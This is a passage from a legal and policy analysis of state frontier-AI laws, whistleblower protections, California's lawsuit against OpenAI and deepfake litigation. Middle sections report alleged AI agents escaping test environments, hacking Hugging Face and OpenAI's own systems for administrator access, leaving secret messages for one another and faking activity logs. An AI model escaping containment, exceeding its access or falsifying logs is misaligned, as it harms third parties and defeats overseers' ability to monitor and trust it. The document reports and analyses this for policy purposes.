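Davis Wright Tremaine describes the department's rulemaking and enforcement authority as broad. DIGIT can write regulations to implement the act, and it may consider making developers report or publish more than the act requires. The act's examples include information gathered after an incident and copies of developers' frameworks. If a "short and plain statement" gave too little detail, DIGIT could require more by regulation, but California's Office of Emergency Services can't. DIGIT might also be able to require reports of escapes that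 hurt nobody, although a developer would probably challenge such a rule in court. The act doesn't expressly let DIGIT inspect a company or test its models.

Each large frontier developer must file a disclosure statement with DIGIT covering its ownership and contacts, and renew it at least every two years. A privately held developer has to name everyone who owns, or has owned in the previous five years, 5 percent or more of it. For publicly traded companies the threshold is 50 percent, so many of them may have nobody to name. The filings will show officials who controls a private company and whom to call in an emergency, but they won't help much in judging whether its safety claims are true.

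Each developer also pays a pro rata share of the cost of oversight. This gives DIGIT a source of funding besides the general state budget, though the act doesn't specify whether the shares are equal or depend on something like revenue.

From January 2028, DIGIT must produce a yearly report with anonymous, aggregated information about incidents and any changes it recommends to the act. It can share more with other governments, including the confidential summaries of risks from internal use. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) suggests that states could exchange such reports securely over a platform that financial regulators already have.

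By early December 2026, DIGIT was open but still very new. Governor Hochul had announced its first full-time hire on September 21, about three months before the act takes effect. The hire, deputy director Marc Gilman, is a technology lawyer and former head of compliance at an AI security company (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). DIGIT opened its registration portal on November 10, and large developers have until January 1 to register (EconoTimes, 2026, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*). The attorney general announced a separate enforcement unit on November 17 and was still hiring for it.

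A compliance lawyer is a sensible choice to set up registration and filing, but judging a developer's risk assessment takes people who can test models. As part of the state's plans for this, Hochul announced a center in November that will test frontier systems independently and train safety experts (Spangler, 2026, *AI testing facility to be opened in NYS, Gov. Hochul says*).

Two legislators introduced a stronger bill, known as the RAISE Act 2.0, at the end of October. It would require state-licensed examiners to evaluate developers' safety practices and risk assessments, StateScoop reported. Licensing would let New York help decide who is competent to check a developer, a power Illinois lacks. The bill would also let DIGIT limit the computing power developers use for training when necessary to reduce catastrophic risk. Since the most demanding state proposals have tended to fail, the examiner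 requirement might be more likely to pass as a separate bill.

### Whom the whistleblower rules protect

Employees may notice problems that a yearly audit or a state office would miss. SB 53 bars frontier developers from retaliating against employees who report certain dangers, but this protection covers only those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". A safety tester who catches a model deceiving its monitors would qualify. An engineer on another team who found the same behavior might not, and a contractor wouldn't.

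Illinois adopted almost the same rule. In both states, the employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the developer is exposing the public to a "specific and substantial danger" through a catastrophic risk or that it has violated the act. The employee can report this to the attorney general, a federal authority, or someone in the company with the power to act on it. In Illinois, the employee can also report it to the state's emergency management agency. The rule doesn't cover giving the information to a newspaper.

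Large developers in Illinois must also offer employees an anonymous internal channel for reports. They must give the person who made a report monthly updates and share reports with officers and directors every quarter, except with any officer or director the report accuses.

Early drafts of SB 53 would have protected whistleblowing by any employee, contractor, board member or corporate officer. Amendments in the first week of September 2025 narrowed these protections, although the experts Newsom convened had recommended covering contractors and third parties. San Francisco Public Press reports that AI companies often have more contractors than employees. The Signals Network, which represents whistleblowers, called the narrower scope concerning. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, which had supported an early draft, said an employee would now need "a crystal ball" to show that a risk would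 cause enough damage.

SB 53 protects many reports made before anyone has been hurt, because it covers predicted catastrophes and violations of law. The newspaper described these as exceptions in a law that mostly protects reports made afterward, which makes the law sound less protective than it is. An employee who reports a catastrophic risk needs reasonable cause to believe in the danger, not proof that it will happen. A large developer violates SB 53 by breaking its own framework, so a tester could report a skipped safety test that the framework required, even if the model turned out to be harmless.

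The law leaves out many people and dangers, as its critics say. A tester who feared a model might kill ten people would have no protection unless the developer had also violated the law. California's general whistleblower statute protects other employees who report suspected violations, but it generally doesn't help an engineer who reports a danger that doesn't involve a violation.

Sunny Gandhi of Encode, which co-sponsored SB 53, defended the narrower wording to the newspaper. He said that if too many people were protected, more of them might use the protection unfairly against companies, and that the sponsors took developers' concerns about trade secrets seriously. The trade secrets argument is fairly weak, because the law protects reports to officials and within the company, not leaks to the public. Unfair use is a more reasonable worry, since a worker who expected to be fired could file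 a report and then claim retaliation. But companies in aviation, rail and car manufacturing face the same risk, and federal law protects all their employees and contractors.

Wiener called SB 53 "a very bold new step" because it protects reports about practices that may be legal. The newspaper found that laws for other dangerous industries had protected such reports for years. The table draws mainly on the newspaper's comparison.

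| Law | People covered | Protected reports |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Employees, contractors, advisers and board members | Risks of serious harm |
| SB 53 and Illinois SB 315 | Employees who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | Substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act |
| New York's general whistleblower law | Employees, whatever their role | Substantial and specific danger to public health or safety |
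| Federal aviation, motor vehicle and rail laws | Employees and contractors | Safety hazards or violations of law |

New York's amended RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, but an older state law gives employees there broader protection than SB 53 gives employees in California. Under the New York law, employees don't need to hold a special safety role, and the danger they report doesn't need to be catastrophic. In September 2026, the attorney general invited AI workers to report unsafe or illegal practices anonymously through a secure portal, according to *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026).

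Employees can also have a lot of money at stake. William Saunders, who used to work at OpenAI, told a US Senate committee in 2024 that departing staff would lose all their equity unless they signed an agreement not to criticize the company. The newspaper noted that SB 53 doesn't mention such threats to equity. But the law does bar contracts that prevent protected reports, so a company probably couldn't use this kind of agreement to keep a safety tester from going to the attorney general. An engineer outside the covered group couldn't rely on that rule.

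## Enforcing the law against a frontier developer

A whistleblower's warning or a critical audit leads to a penalty only if an attorney general decides to sue. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November 2026 over the attack on Hugging Face and other escapes by its models. He based the case on two older laws that apply to all businesses, and he did not seek the penalties in SB 53.

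### Who may sue, and for how much

Under California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, which contains SB 53's penalties, a large frontier developer can be liable for failing to publish or send a required document, making a prohibited false or misleading statement, failing to report a critical safety incident, or failing to comply with its own framework. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, but the section has no rule for counting violations. If a developer skips three tests that its framework requires before a release, a court could find one violation or three.

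In New York and Illinois, a developer's first violation can bring a penalty as high as $1 million, and the maximum rises to $3 million for each later one. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* confirms the figures for Illinois. As in California, the attorney general pursues these penalties. Both states also set a daily penalty of up to $1,000 for failing to file a disclosure statement, so a full year of refusal would cost at most $365,000. Illinois has a stronger sanction on paper, because a large developer without a current statement on file generally may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*.

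These sums are small for the companies involved. A developer at the threshold of $500 million in annual revenue takes in $1 million in under 18 hours and $3 million in a little over two days. A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million in about 26 minutes.

Suppose that skipping a required test lets a developer release a model one week early, and that the model brings in $5 million a week. Even if the state were certain to catch the violation and win the maximum penalty of $1 million, the developer would come out $4 million ahead. If the chance of that penalty were one in ten, the expected cost would be $100,000. Kwame Raoul, the Illinois attorney general, conceded at the signing of his state's act that "one could argue that $3 million is not enough" but called it a beginning, according to Fisher Phillips' *Strict AI Safety Rules Coming to Illinois*.

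A lawsuit can also expose embarrassing documents and worry customers, which matters to a company that sells to banks and governments. But SB 53's penalty section provides only for fines. The court orders available under SB 1047 could have been far more useful than a fine while an unsafe test was still running.

### From the attack to the lawsuit

State officials said at an August 10 hearing that the Hugging Face attack fell below SB 53's reporting threshold. At the same hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", Mission Local reported.

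Bonta announced a formal investigation in early September. He said his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start", according to *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), a summary of a Politico report in the trade newsletter Shopifreaks. On September 30 he served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) adds that his department was monitoring the rest of the industry's compliance with state law.

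Bonta sued 47 days later, on November 16, in San Francisco Superior Court. The defendants are OpenAI Group PBC, which runs the business, and the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation. No court has yet tested the allegations in the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment, with their usual protections removed and without proper oversight. He alleges that in the weeks before the attack, the company ignored or missed signs that its agents had already escaped and were misusing other people's systems. Agents also allegedly broke into OpenAI's own infrastructure and gained administrator-level access to critical systems.

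Bonta also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public. The company had given assurances that it tested its models in secure environments and monitored them closely, but he says it was failing to follow its own internal policies. He alleges that OpenAI refused to give investigators detailed information about all the incidents it knew of. He wrote that its answers to his subpoenas consisted of "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders.

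The complaint alleges that OpenAI publicly disclosed only 27 incidents in which it lost control of its agents during testing, but admitted to Bonta's office that there had been more than 80, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). That gap looks bad, but it doesn't prove deception by itself. Some of the undisclosed incidents may have been trivial, and a company could reasonably leave those out of a public account. The gap would be strong evidence of deception if OpenAI had implied that its list was complete, or had described its controls as working while it knew of dozens of failures.

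### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort to understand and address misaligned model activity", and that California's lawsuit appeared to single out OpenAI over a challenge every major AI lab had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) gives a fuller version of the statement, in which the company added that it had published a technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified affected organizations and strengthened its safeguards.

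OpenAI could argue that other labs have lost control of models too. This is a weak defense against the charge of deception, which depends on what OpenAI itself told people. It is a stronger defense against the charge of unsafe testing, because a judge might compare OpenAI's precautions with its competitors'. The improvements since July could persuade a judge that a strict court order is no longer necessary, but they don't settle whether OpenAI broke the law earlier.

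The independent report also can't show whether OpenAI ignored warnings, which is central to Bonta's case. METR and Redwood Research, the research groups that wrote it, could examine only the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, although OpenAI acknowledged noticing irregular activity in May. According to Mission Local, the groups also agreed not to investigate how well the company's safeguards had worked.

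Bonta repeated in his November 22 newsletter that OpenAI had "disregarded red flags", according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). No judge appears to have ruled on any of the claims by early December.

### What the state has to prove

The complaint's caption cites California's Unfair Competition Law and the Civil Code section on ending public nuisances, but not SB 53. These laws differ in what the state must prove and what a court can order.

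| Route | What the state must show | What the court can order |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | A large frontier developer broke one of the act's duties | Up to $1 million per violation |
| Unfair Competition Law | A business practice was unlawful, unfair or likely to deceive the public | An end to the practice, repayment of money, and up to $2,500 per violation by each defendant |
| Public nuisance | The defendant caused a substantial and unreasonable interference with a right that many people share | Steps to end the nuisance |

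Under the Unfair Competition Law, the state needs to show only that a practice was unlawful, unfair or fraudulent, not all three. A practice is unlawful if it broke some other law, so Bonta could use a violation of SB 53 to support this claim without seeking SB 53's own penalties. OpenAI's alleged failure to follow internal policies might qualify, but only if those policies were part of the framework that SB 53 required it to follow.

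To meet the "fraudulent" standard, the state only has to show that members of the public were likely to be deceived. It doesn't have to prove that OpenAI meant to deceive them. The older law covers more than SB 53's own ban on misleading statements, which excuses reasonable statements made in good faith and doesn't apply to claims about ordinary cybersecurity. However, courts usually disregard vague boasts, so a promise to take safety seriously would probably not be enough. A claim of constant monitoring is more specific, and the state can check it against OpenAI's records.

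"Unfair" is the least predictable of the three, because California courts have used several tests for it. A common one weighs the harm a practice causes against the business's reasons for it. OpenAI could argue that it has to remove a model's protections to find out how dangerous the model is, and that the public benefits from knowing. That is a good argument for running such tests, but not for running them in an environment the models could escape from.

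The nuisance claim is probably harder to win. According to Boone, Bonta argues that OpenAI's conduct could endanger critical infrastructure, institutions and the public. But the attack on Hugging Face mainly harmed one company. Xinhua reports that Hugging Face found the agents had accessed five customer datasets, and no other customer-facing models, datasets or applications. The state therefore has to persuade a judge that OpenAI's testing interferes with the rights of everyone who depends on the internet, including people no agent has attacked.

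Bonta can cite a 2017 decision in which a California appeals court upheld a nuisance judgment against paint manufacturers that had promoted lead paint for use in homes while knowing it was dangerous. He similarly alleges that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous. But the lead paint was already on the walls of many houses, whereas much of the danger from OpenAI's future tests is predicted.

### How $2,500 can become a large penalty

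If the court treated each of 80 losses of control as one violation by each of the two defendants, the maximum penalty under the Unfair Competition Law would be $400,000 (80 × 2 × $2,500), less than half the maximum for a single violation of SB 53.

Misleading statements can lead to far larger total penalties, because a court may consider how many people the statements reached. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, although the trial judge had set the penalty at only $1,250 per violation. If a judge found that 100,000 Californians had received a misleading safety claim from OpenAI and counted each as a violation, the maximum would be $250 million for each defendant. Judges have wide discretion over these penalties, though, and a technical document that few customers read would lead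 to far fewer violations than an advertisement.

Court orders could matter more to OpenAI than the penalties. Bonta wants a judge to make the company change how it tests models and give up any profits from the alleged violations. Profits from a test would be hard to calculate, since an unreleased model earns nothing directly. An order to monitor every test, or to keep certain models off the internet, would affect the company's work immediately.

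### Whether the older laws make SB 53 unnecessary

SB 53 has no general duty to test models safely. Under it, Attorney General Bonta can act on a careless test only if the developer broke its own framework, made a misleading public statement or failed to report an incident as required. The older laws let him challenge the testing itself. They also have no threshold for computing power or revenue, so they could apply to a well-funded laboratory with no sales, which would not be subject to SB 53's penalties.

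Someone who doubts the need for frontier AI laws could take this as evidence that general law is enough. Companies also had some notice, since *California AG's Legal Advisory on the Application of Existing Laws to AI* told developers that the state's consumer protection, civil rights, competition and privacy laws apply to them.

But a state that files a case may not win it, and the older laws are a poor way to learn of danger early because they don't require a developer to tell the state that a model has escaped. OpenAI reported the July attack to the European Union's AI Office, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. California's reporting rule probably didn't apply.

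General laws also give developers little idea of what they must do. To rule on the nuisance claim, a judge would have to decide whether OpenAI's conduct was unreasonable, without the list of factors that accompanied SB 1047's duty of care. Developers who wanted to avoid that duty because it was vague could therefore be held to a less specific standard.

Wiener told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the attack. He may be right, because the bill's duties applied before any disaster occurred. But the known damage was far below the bill's $500 million threshold for a cyberattack, so the state would have had to show that OpenAI's models posed an unreasonable risk of much greater harm.

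SB 53 can still help a case under the older laws, because a prosecutor can compare a developer's published framework with its internal records. It isn't clear that SB 53 produced any of the statements at issue here, since Bonta describes assurances that OpenAI had made repeatedly over the years. But a published framework would make a similar case much easier against a developer that had previously said little about safety.

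The same prospect gives developers a reason to promise less. A prosecutor can more easily show that a company broke a published commitment to monitor every agent at all times than a promise of "appropriate" monitoring. SB 53 does little to prevent this because it sets no minimum. If the lawsuit succeeds mainly because of OpenAI's specific assurances, other developers' lawyers will probably advise them to write vaguer ones.

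### Suits by private groups and other states

The frontier laws don't let the public sue over violations, but the Unfair Competition Law sometimes does. Four nonprofits, including Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under it that same month. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) says that "Defendants must be stopped" and alleges that the companies have no reliable way to control their systems.

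Unlike Bonta, private plaintiffs must show that they lost money or property because of the practice, although California courts sometimes let an organization meet this test by showing that it diverted resources to respond. Private plaintiffs also can't collect civil penalties. Their case is much more ambitious than his because it challenges how the whole industry develops frontier AI, and a judge may be reluctant to decide such a question under a consumer protection statute.

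Other states have similar laws. Florida sued OpenAI over ChatGPT in June, alleging deceptive practices and public nuisance and seeking up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). At least eight states were already suing the company over harm from its chatbot when California filed its case about testing.

### Whether the state can investigate a frontier developer

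Bonta has acknowledged that he doesn't know the full extent of the alleged violations, and he blames OpenAI's lack of transparency. Suing is partly a way to find out. An attorney general can subpoena information before filing a case, but if a company holds back, the state has to ask a judge to enforce the demand. Once a case is under way, both sides must exchange evidence under the supervision of a judge, who can punish a party that refuses. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) treats the alleged obstruction as a central part of the case. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with Bonta's office.

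METR found that the agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their own activity logs, according to Mission Local. A lawyer who receives those logs therefore needs someone who can work out which entries are genuine and what OpenAI's staff could have seen at the time.

Bonta's office seems to have expected this problem. In 2025 it announced plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists" (Cease, Weaver and colleagues, 2025, *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*). The complaint names eight lawyers working under Bonta, but the state is unlikely to match the number of engineers OpenAI can assign to explaining its own systems. That gap is a practical argument for the outside audits that California removed from SB 53. An auditor who had already examined a developer's testing could give investigators a record made before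 anyone expected a lawsuit.

### Commitments that bind only OpenAI

California also has an agreement specific to OpenAI. Bonta was one of the officials who cleared the company's restructuring in 2025. Shopifreaks reports that he signed a binding agreement requiring security commitments from OpenAI, including an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model.

Such an agreement can be simpler to enforce than a general law because the state would have to prove that OpenAI broke a promise, not that the public was misled or that a danger affected a whole community. But if the committee has to review a model only before release, it might never have examined the unreleased model that took part in the July attack.

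The agreement came about because OpenAI wanted official clearance to restructure, which gave Bonta an unusual opportunity to ask for commitments in return. He has no comparable leverage over a developer that was never a nonprofit and has no restructuring to clear.

He could get more commitments of this kind by settling the lawsuit, perhaps including outside monitors and exact rules for isolating test environments. A settlement might also take effect years before a final judgment. But it would bind only OpenAI, and without a ruling, other developers still wouldn't know whether California's older laws require the same precautions of them.

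## Writing deepfake and disclosure rules that survive in court

No court appears to have decided whether a state can make a frontier developer publish a safety framework. But judges' reasoning about other state AI laws that restrict or require speech gives some idea of how SB 53 would fare. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down two California laws on election deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio of candidates and officials). Judges have let three other laws stand without finally deciding whether they are constitutional: Minnesota's laws on election deepfakes and sexual deepfakes, and a California law that makes developers describe their training data.

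### Two federal limits on state laws

The First Amendment to the US Constitution stops governments, including the states, from restricting freedom of speech, and limits laws that force people or companies to speak. When a law is challenged on these grounds, the judge first chooses which test to apply, and that choice often decides the case. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes three tests, two of them named after Supreme Court cases.

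| Test | Speech it usually applies to | What the state must show |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | Speech that a law restricts or requires because of its content | The law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest |
| *Central Hudson* | Commercial speech, such as advertising | The law directly advances a substantial interest and isn't more extensive than necessary |
| *Zauderer* | Purely factual and uncontroversial statements that a law requires in commercial speech | The statement is reasonably related to a substantial interest and isn't unduly burdensome |

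Courts rarely uphold laws under strict scrutiny, but they uphold most disclosure laws under the more lenient *Zauderer* test. A state can probably make a food company list the sugar in its cereal, but a court would almost certainly strike down a law making the company publish an opinion on sugar taxes.

The other limit is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal statute. It generally protects websites from liability for what their users post, and states can't impose liability that conflicts with that protection. If someone posts a defamatory video on X, the victim can sue the person who posted it but usually not X. The statute covers only material that somebody else provided, so a company whose own AI model generates an image has a weaker claim to protection, though courts haven't settled the point.

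### How California lost its ban on election deepfakes

In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who makes political videos as "Mr Reagan", posted a parody of a campaign ad for Vice President Kamala Harris in which an AI imitation of her voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". Kohls labeled the video parody, but Governor Newsom denounced it and in September signed two laws on election deepfakes, AB 2839 and AB 2655. Kohls sued minutes later, according to Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), a case history by the group that represents him.

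AB 2839 applied to people who distributed deceptive election material in the 120 days before an election and sometimes the 60 days after it, according to Ballotpedia's *AI deepfake policy in California*. The law covered only material that would look authentic to a reasonable person and was reasonably likely either to harm a candidate's reputation or chances or to undermine confidence in the result.

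Judge John Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California blocked the law in October 2024 and struck it down the following August. In *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), he accepted that California had a compelling interest in protecting elections. Before the 2024 New Hampshire primary, for example, robocalls imitating President Biden had urged people not to vote. But strict scrutiny also required the state to use the least restrictive means, and Mendez found that it hadn't.

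Mendez objected partly to the law's breadth. It punished content that was likely to cause harm, whereas fraud law requires that someone relied on the falsehood and was injured. The law was also one-sided, since a fake video of a candidate insulting veterans could be illegal but one of the same candidate rescuing a child was not. He called this viewpoint discrimination, which courts treat as especially suspect.

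He also criticized the rule that let anyone who received the material sue, and seek damages even from someone who had only reposted it. Defamation law generally limits such claims to the person whose reputation suffered. Under AB 2839, a politician's supporters could have filed many lawsuits against a comedian without the politician taking part.

California answered that the law exempted satire, but the exemption required a label, and the required text size would often make the label fill the whole screen. An appeals court had already rejected a warning that took up 20 percent of an advertisement. Mendez wrote that a mandatory disclaimer "would kill the joke". He also found the law too vague, and Kohls's lawyers note that California couldn't say whether the Harris video violated it.

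Mendez suggested several narrower laws:

- a ban on false speech that actually interferes with voters, coerces them or intimidates them;
- a ban on demonstrably false statements about when, where or how to vote;
- a right to sue that belongs only to candidates whom unprotected false speech has harmed.

A rule against false claims about voting dates would be easy to apply, because a judge can look up the right date. But it would miss a fake recording of a candidate taking a bribe, released two days before the election. The candidate could sue for defamation, but a ruling in their favor might come long after the recording had lost them the election.

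California's expert similarly argued that deepfakes spread too quickly for the government to counter them. Mendez preferred the challengers' evidence that X's Community Notes and xAI's chatbot Grok already help people identify false content. This is the least convincing part of his opinion. A correction helps only if it reaches the people who saw the fake, and a company can withdraw such tools at any time. But the burden of proof was on California, and Mendez found that the state hadn't explored the alternatives. A legislature that wants to try again should first collect evidence that corrections fail.

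### Why platforms were beyond the state's reach

The companion law, AB 2655, would have required large platforms to block deceptive election content that users posted, according to MediaPost's *Musk, Rumble And Others Battle California AG Over Deep Fake Law*. X Corp. and the video platform Rumble challenged it. Mendez ruled for them from the bench in August 2025, saying that no part of the law "can be salvaged from Section 230's broad preemption framework", according to Daily Journal's *Federal judge strikes down California deepfake law* (2025).

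The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (2025) protects only X Corp. and Rumble from state enforcement of the law. But its reasoning covers every provider of an interactive computer service, so other platforms could cite it. Mendez did not decide whether AB 2655 also violated the First Amendment.

California appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, in September 2025, and the appeal still seemed to be pending in August 2026. Even if the state wins on Section 230, the free speech claims will remain. The challengers argue that AB 2655 singles out political content and leads platforms to remove too much.

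California's legislature could rewrite AB 2839 along the lines Mendez suggested. But if his reading of Section 230 is right, no state can punish a platform for leaving up a user's election deepfake, however carefully it drafts its law, unless Congress amends the statute.

### Why Minnesota's election law is still in force

Minnesota's 2023 law makes it a crime to spread a deepfake in the 90 days before an election if the person depicted did not consent and the deepfake is intended to injure a candidate or influence the result. The version quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law* (2026) applies to anyone who "knows or reasonably should know" that the item is a deepfake.

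Kohls challenged this law too, together with Mary Franson, a Republican state legislator. His labels hurt his case in Minnesota, where the judge considered the videos such obvious parodies that nobody would take them for authentic, according to FindLaw. He therefore faced no real threat of prosecution and lacked standing, the right to bring the case. California, by contrast, had conceded that a voter might believe the Harris video, which helped Kohls show that AB 2839 covered it.

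Franson did have standing, but she waited 16 months after the law passed to ask the court to block it. Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the Eighth Circuit, the appeals court that covers Minnesota, held that this delay undercut her claim of urgency. The court later refused to rehear the case. Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Ellison* adds that the case is on hold for possible coordination with a similar suit by X Corp.

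X Corp. hasn't blocked the law either. Law360's *X Corp. v. Ellison* reports that in December 2025 a judge denied the company's request for an early ruling in its favor because it hadn't shown that the law could harm it. FindLaw reports that the company's First Amendment claim may continue.

Minnesota has therefore kept its law because of who sued and when, and the law could still fail. Like AB 2839, it restricts speech based on subject matter, and it adds criminal penalties. Courts have not decided whether its consent requirement narrows it enough, whether the state can punish someone who merely should have known that a video was fake, or whether Section 230 protects platforms from prosecution under it. The state also lost evidence when the judge threw out its expert's declaration for containing fabricated citations generated by AI.

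### Sexual deepfakes and consent

Laws against sexual deepfakes have a firmer legal basis than laws against election deepfakes because they protect an identifiable person who didn't agree to appear in the image. The harm doesn't depend on how voters might react, and the law doesn't have to favor one political viewpoint. In 2020 the Minnesota Supreme Court upheld a law against sharing real sexual images without consent, even under strict scrutiny.

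Laws against fake intimate images are slightly harder to defend than laws against leaked photographs, because a deepfake reveals nothing true about the victim's body. The state has to rely on the victim's humiliation and loss of control, which are serious harms but differ from the disclosure of a secret. A challenger might also argue that a crude sexual cartoon of a politician is satire. Minnesota's newest law partly avoids this problem. It covers images realistic enough that a reasonable person "would believe that the intimate part belongs to the identifiable individual", according to a court filing by the Minnesota Attorney General's Office.

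That law, in force since August 1, 2026, bans "nudification" tools, which turn ordinary photographs of people into sexual images. Minnesota describes it as the first of its kind in the country. Legislators approved it by 197 votes to 1, and the governor signed it in May. xAI sued five days before it took effect. On July 31, a judge refused to suspend the ban temporarily (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Judge denies X.AI’s attempt to stop Minnesota’s AI nudification ban*, 2026). The judge later refused a longer injunction, reasoning that a company facing irreparable harm "would have acted more quickly" (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban*, 2026).

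As with Franson's case, a ruling about delay doesn't establish that the law is constitutional. A ban on a tool can also restrict more than a ban on sharing certain images, because an image generator may have many lawful uses. But such a ban applies to the company that makes the image, so Section 230 is less of an obstacle than it was for AB 2655.

San Francisco pursued similar tools under existing law. In August 2024 its city attorney, David Chiu, sued the operators of 16 popular "nudify" websites under California's Unfair Competition Law, the statute Bonta later used against OpenAI. Chiu's office said the sites had received more than 200 million visits in the first half of that year. By June 2025 it counted ten sites that were offline or unavailable in California, and one operator had agreed to pay $100,000. Some of the remaining operators were hard to identify or based abroad. A site that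 blocks Californians can also still serve someone in Nevada who uploads a photograph of a Californian.

In January 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter over sexual images that Grok had allegedly made of people without their consent, according to AI CERTs, a certification company. The state would have to sue to enforce such a letter. That same month, X announced new limits on Grok's editing of photographs of real people, but regulators in several other countries were also pressing the company, so the change can't be credited to California alone.

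Victims have also sued. A proposed class action filed in California in August 2026 alleges that xAI reused abusive images to train Grok, according to Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says*. According to Minnesota's filing, more than half a billion dollars has been set aside for possible losses from claims over Grok's images and other litigation. If that figure is right, private lawsuits may worry the company more than most penalties in state AI laws.

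The Take It Down Act, which Congress passed in 2025, also makes it a federal crime to publish sexual images of people without their consent, including AI-made ones. Since May 2026 it has required platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. Section 230 does not block this requirement, because Congress can impose duties on platforms that it has barred states from imposing.

None of this shows whether such images have become less common. Minnesota cited an estimate that Grok had generated about three million sexualized images, but that figure was extrapolated and included pictures of people in swimwear or underwear. Ten websites have closed or been blocked, but users can move to other sites or run image models on their own computers. A useful study would count images or victims by the same method before and after a law took effect, and Minnesota's ban has been in force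 for only four months.

### xAI's challenge to the training-data law

California's AB 2013 requires speech instead of restricting it. Since January 1, 2026, developers of generative AI available to Californians have had to post a "high-level summary" of the data they used to build it. The summary must cover twelve topics, including the sources or owners of the datasets, their approximate size, when the developer collected them, and whether they contain personal information, copyrighted material or synthetic data.

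The law has no enforcement section of its own, so the state would have to use the Unfair Competition Law, according to *When Courts Become the Regulator* (Mondaq, 2026). The summaries also have limited use for artists. An illustrator might learn which sources a developer used and when, but the law doesn't expressly require a searchable list of individual works (Popular AI, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, 2026).

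xAI sued on December 29, 2025, three days before the law took effect. It argued that California was compelling it to speak and that this called for strict scrutiny. In its view, the state really wanted to expose supposed bias in training data and so influence what AI models say. It also called AB 2013 a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). A trade secret loses its value once competitors know it, so xAI argued that the state was taking its property without the compensation that the Constitution requires. Its last claim was that the law was too vague to follow.

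On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block AB 2013 while the case continues. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces much of his reasoning. Bernal found that the law probably regulates commercial speech because it helps people compare products. For example, somebody who wants medical answers might reasonably ask whether a model's training included medical data. The language about bias came from a labor group that supported the bill, and the statute itself doesn't require developers to discuss bias.

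xAI lost on trade secrets because it hadn't identified its secrets specifically enough, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026). A company does face an awkward choice here, since describing a secret in a public lawsuit would destroy it. But courts routinely let companies file sensitive evidence under seal. Bernal complained instead of "generalizations and hypotheticals about the AI model development industry", as Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reported. He also rejected the vagueness claim for now, noting that xAI itself used the word "dataset" with ease.

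The ruling was less favorable to California than the result suggests. Bernal was inclined to see the required summaries as factual and uncontroversial, but he applied *Central Hudson* instead of the more lenient *Zauderer* test because the Supreme Court has mostly used *Zauderer* for misleading advertising. He wrote that xAI had "a distinct possibility" of winning under *Central Hudson*, though not yet a likelihood.

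xAI's best argument is that the law may force companies to give up something valuable for very little public benefit. A summary that mentions only "publicly available web data" tells a customer almost nothing, while one detailed enough to be useful might also help a competitor. Bernal acknowledged that consumer curiosity alone usually can't justify a disclosure law, and he left room for xAI to show that the summaries are of little use.

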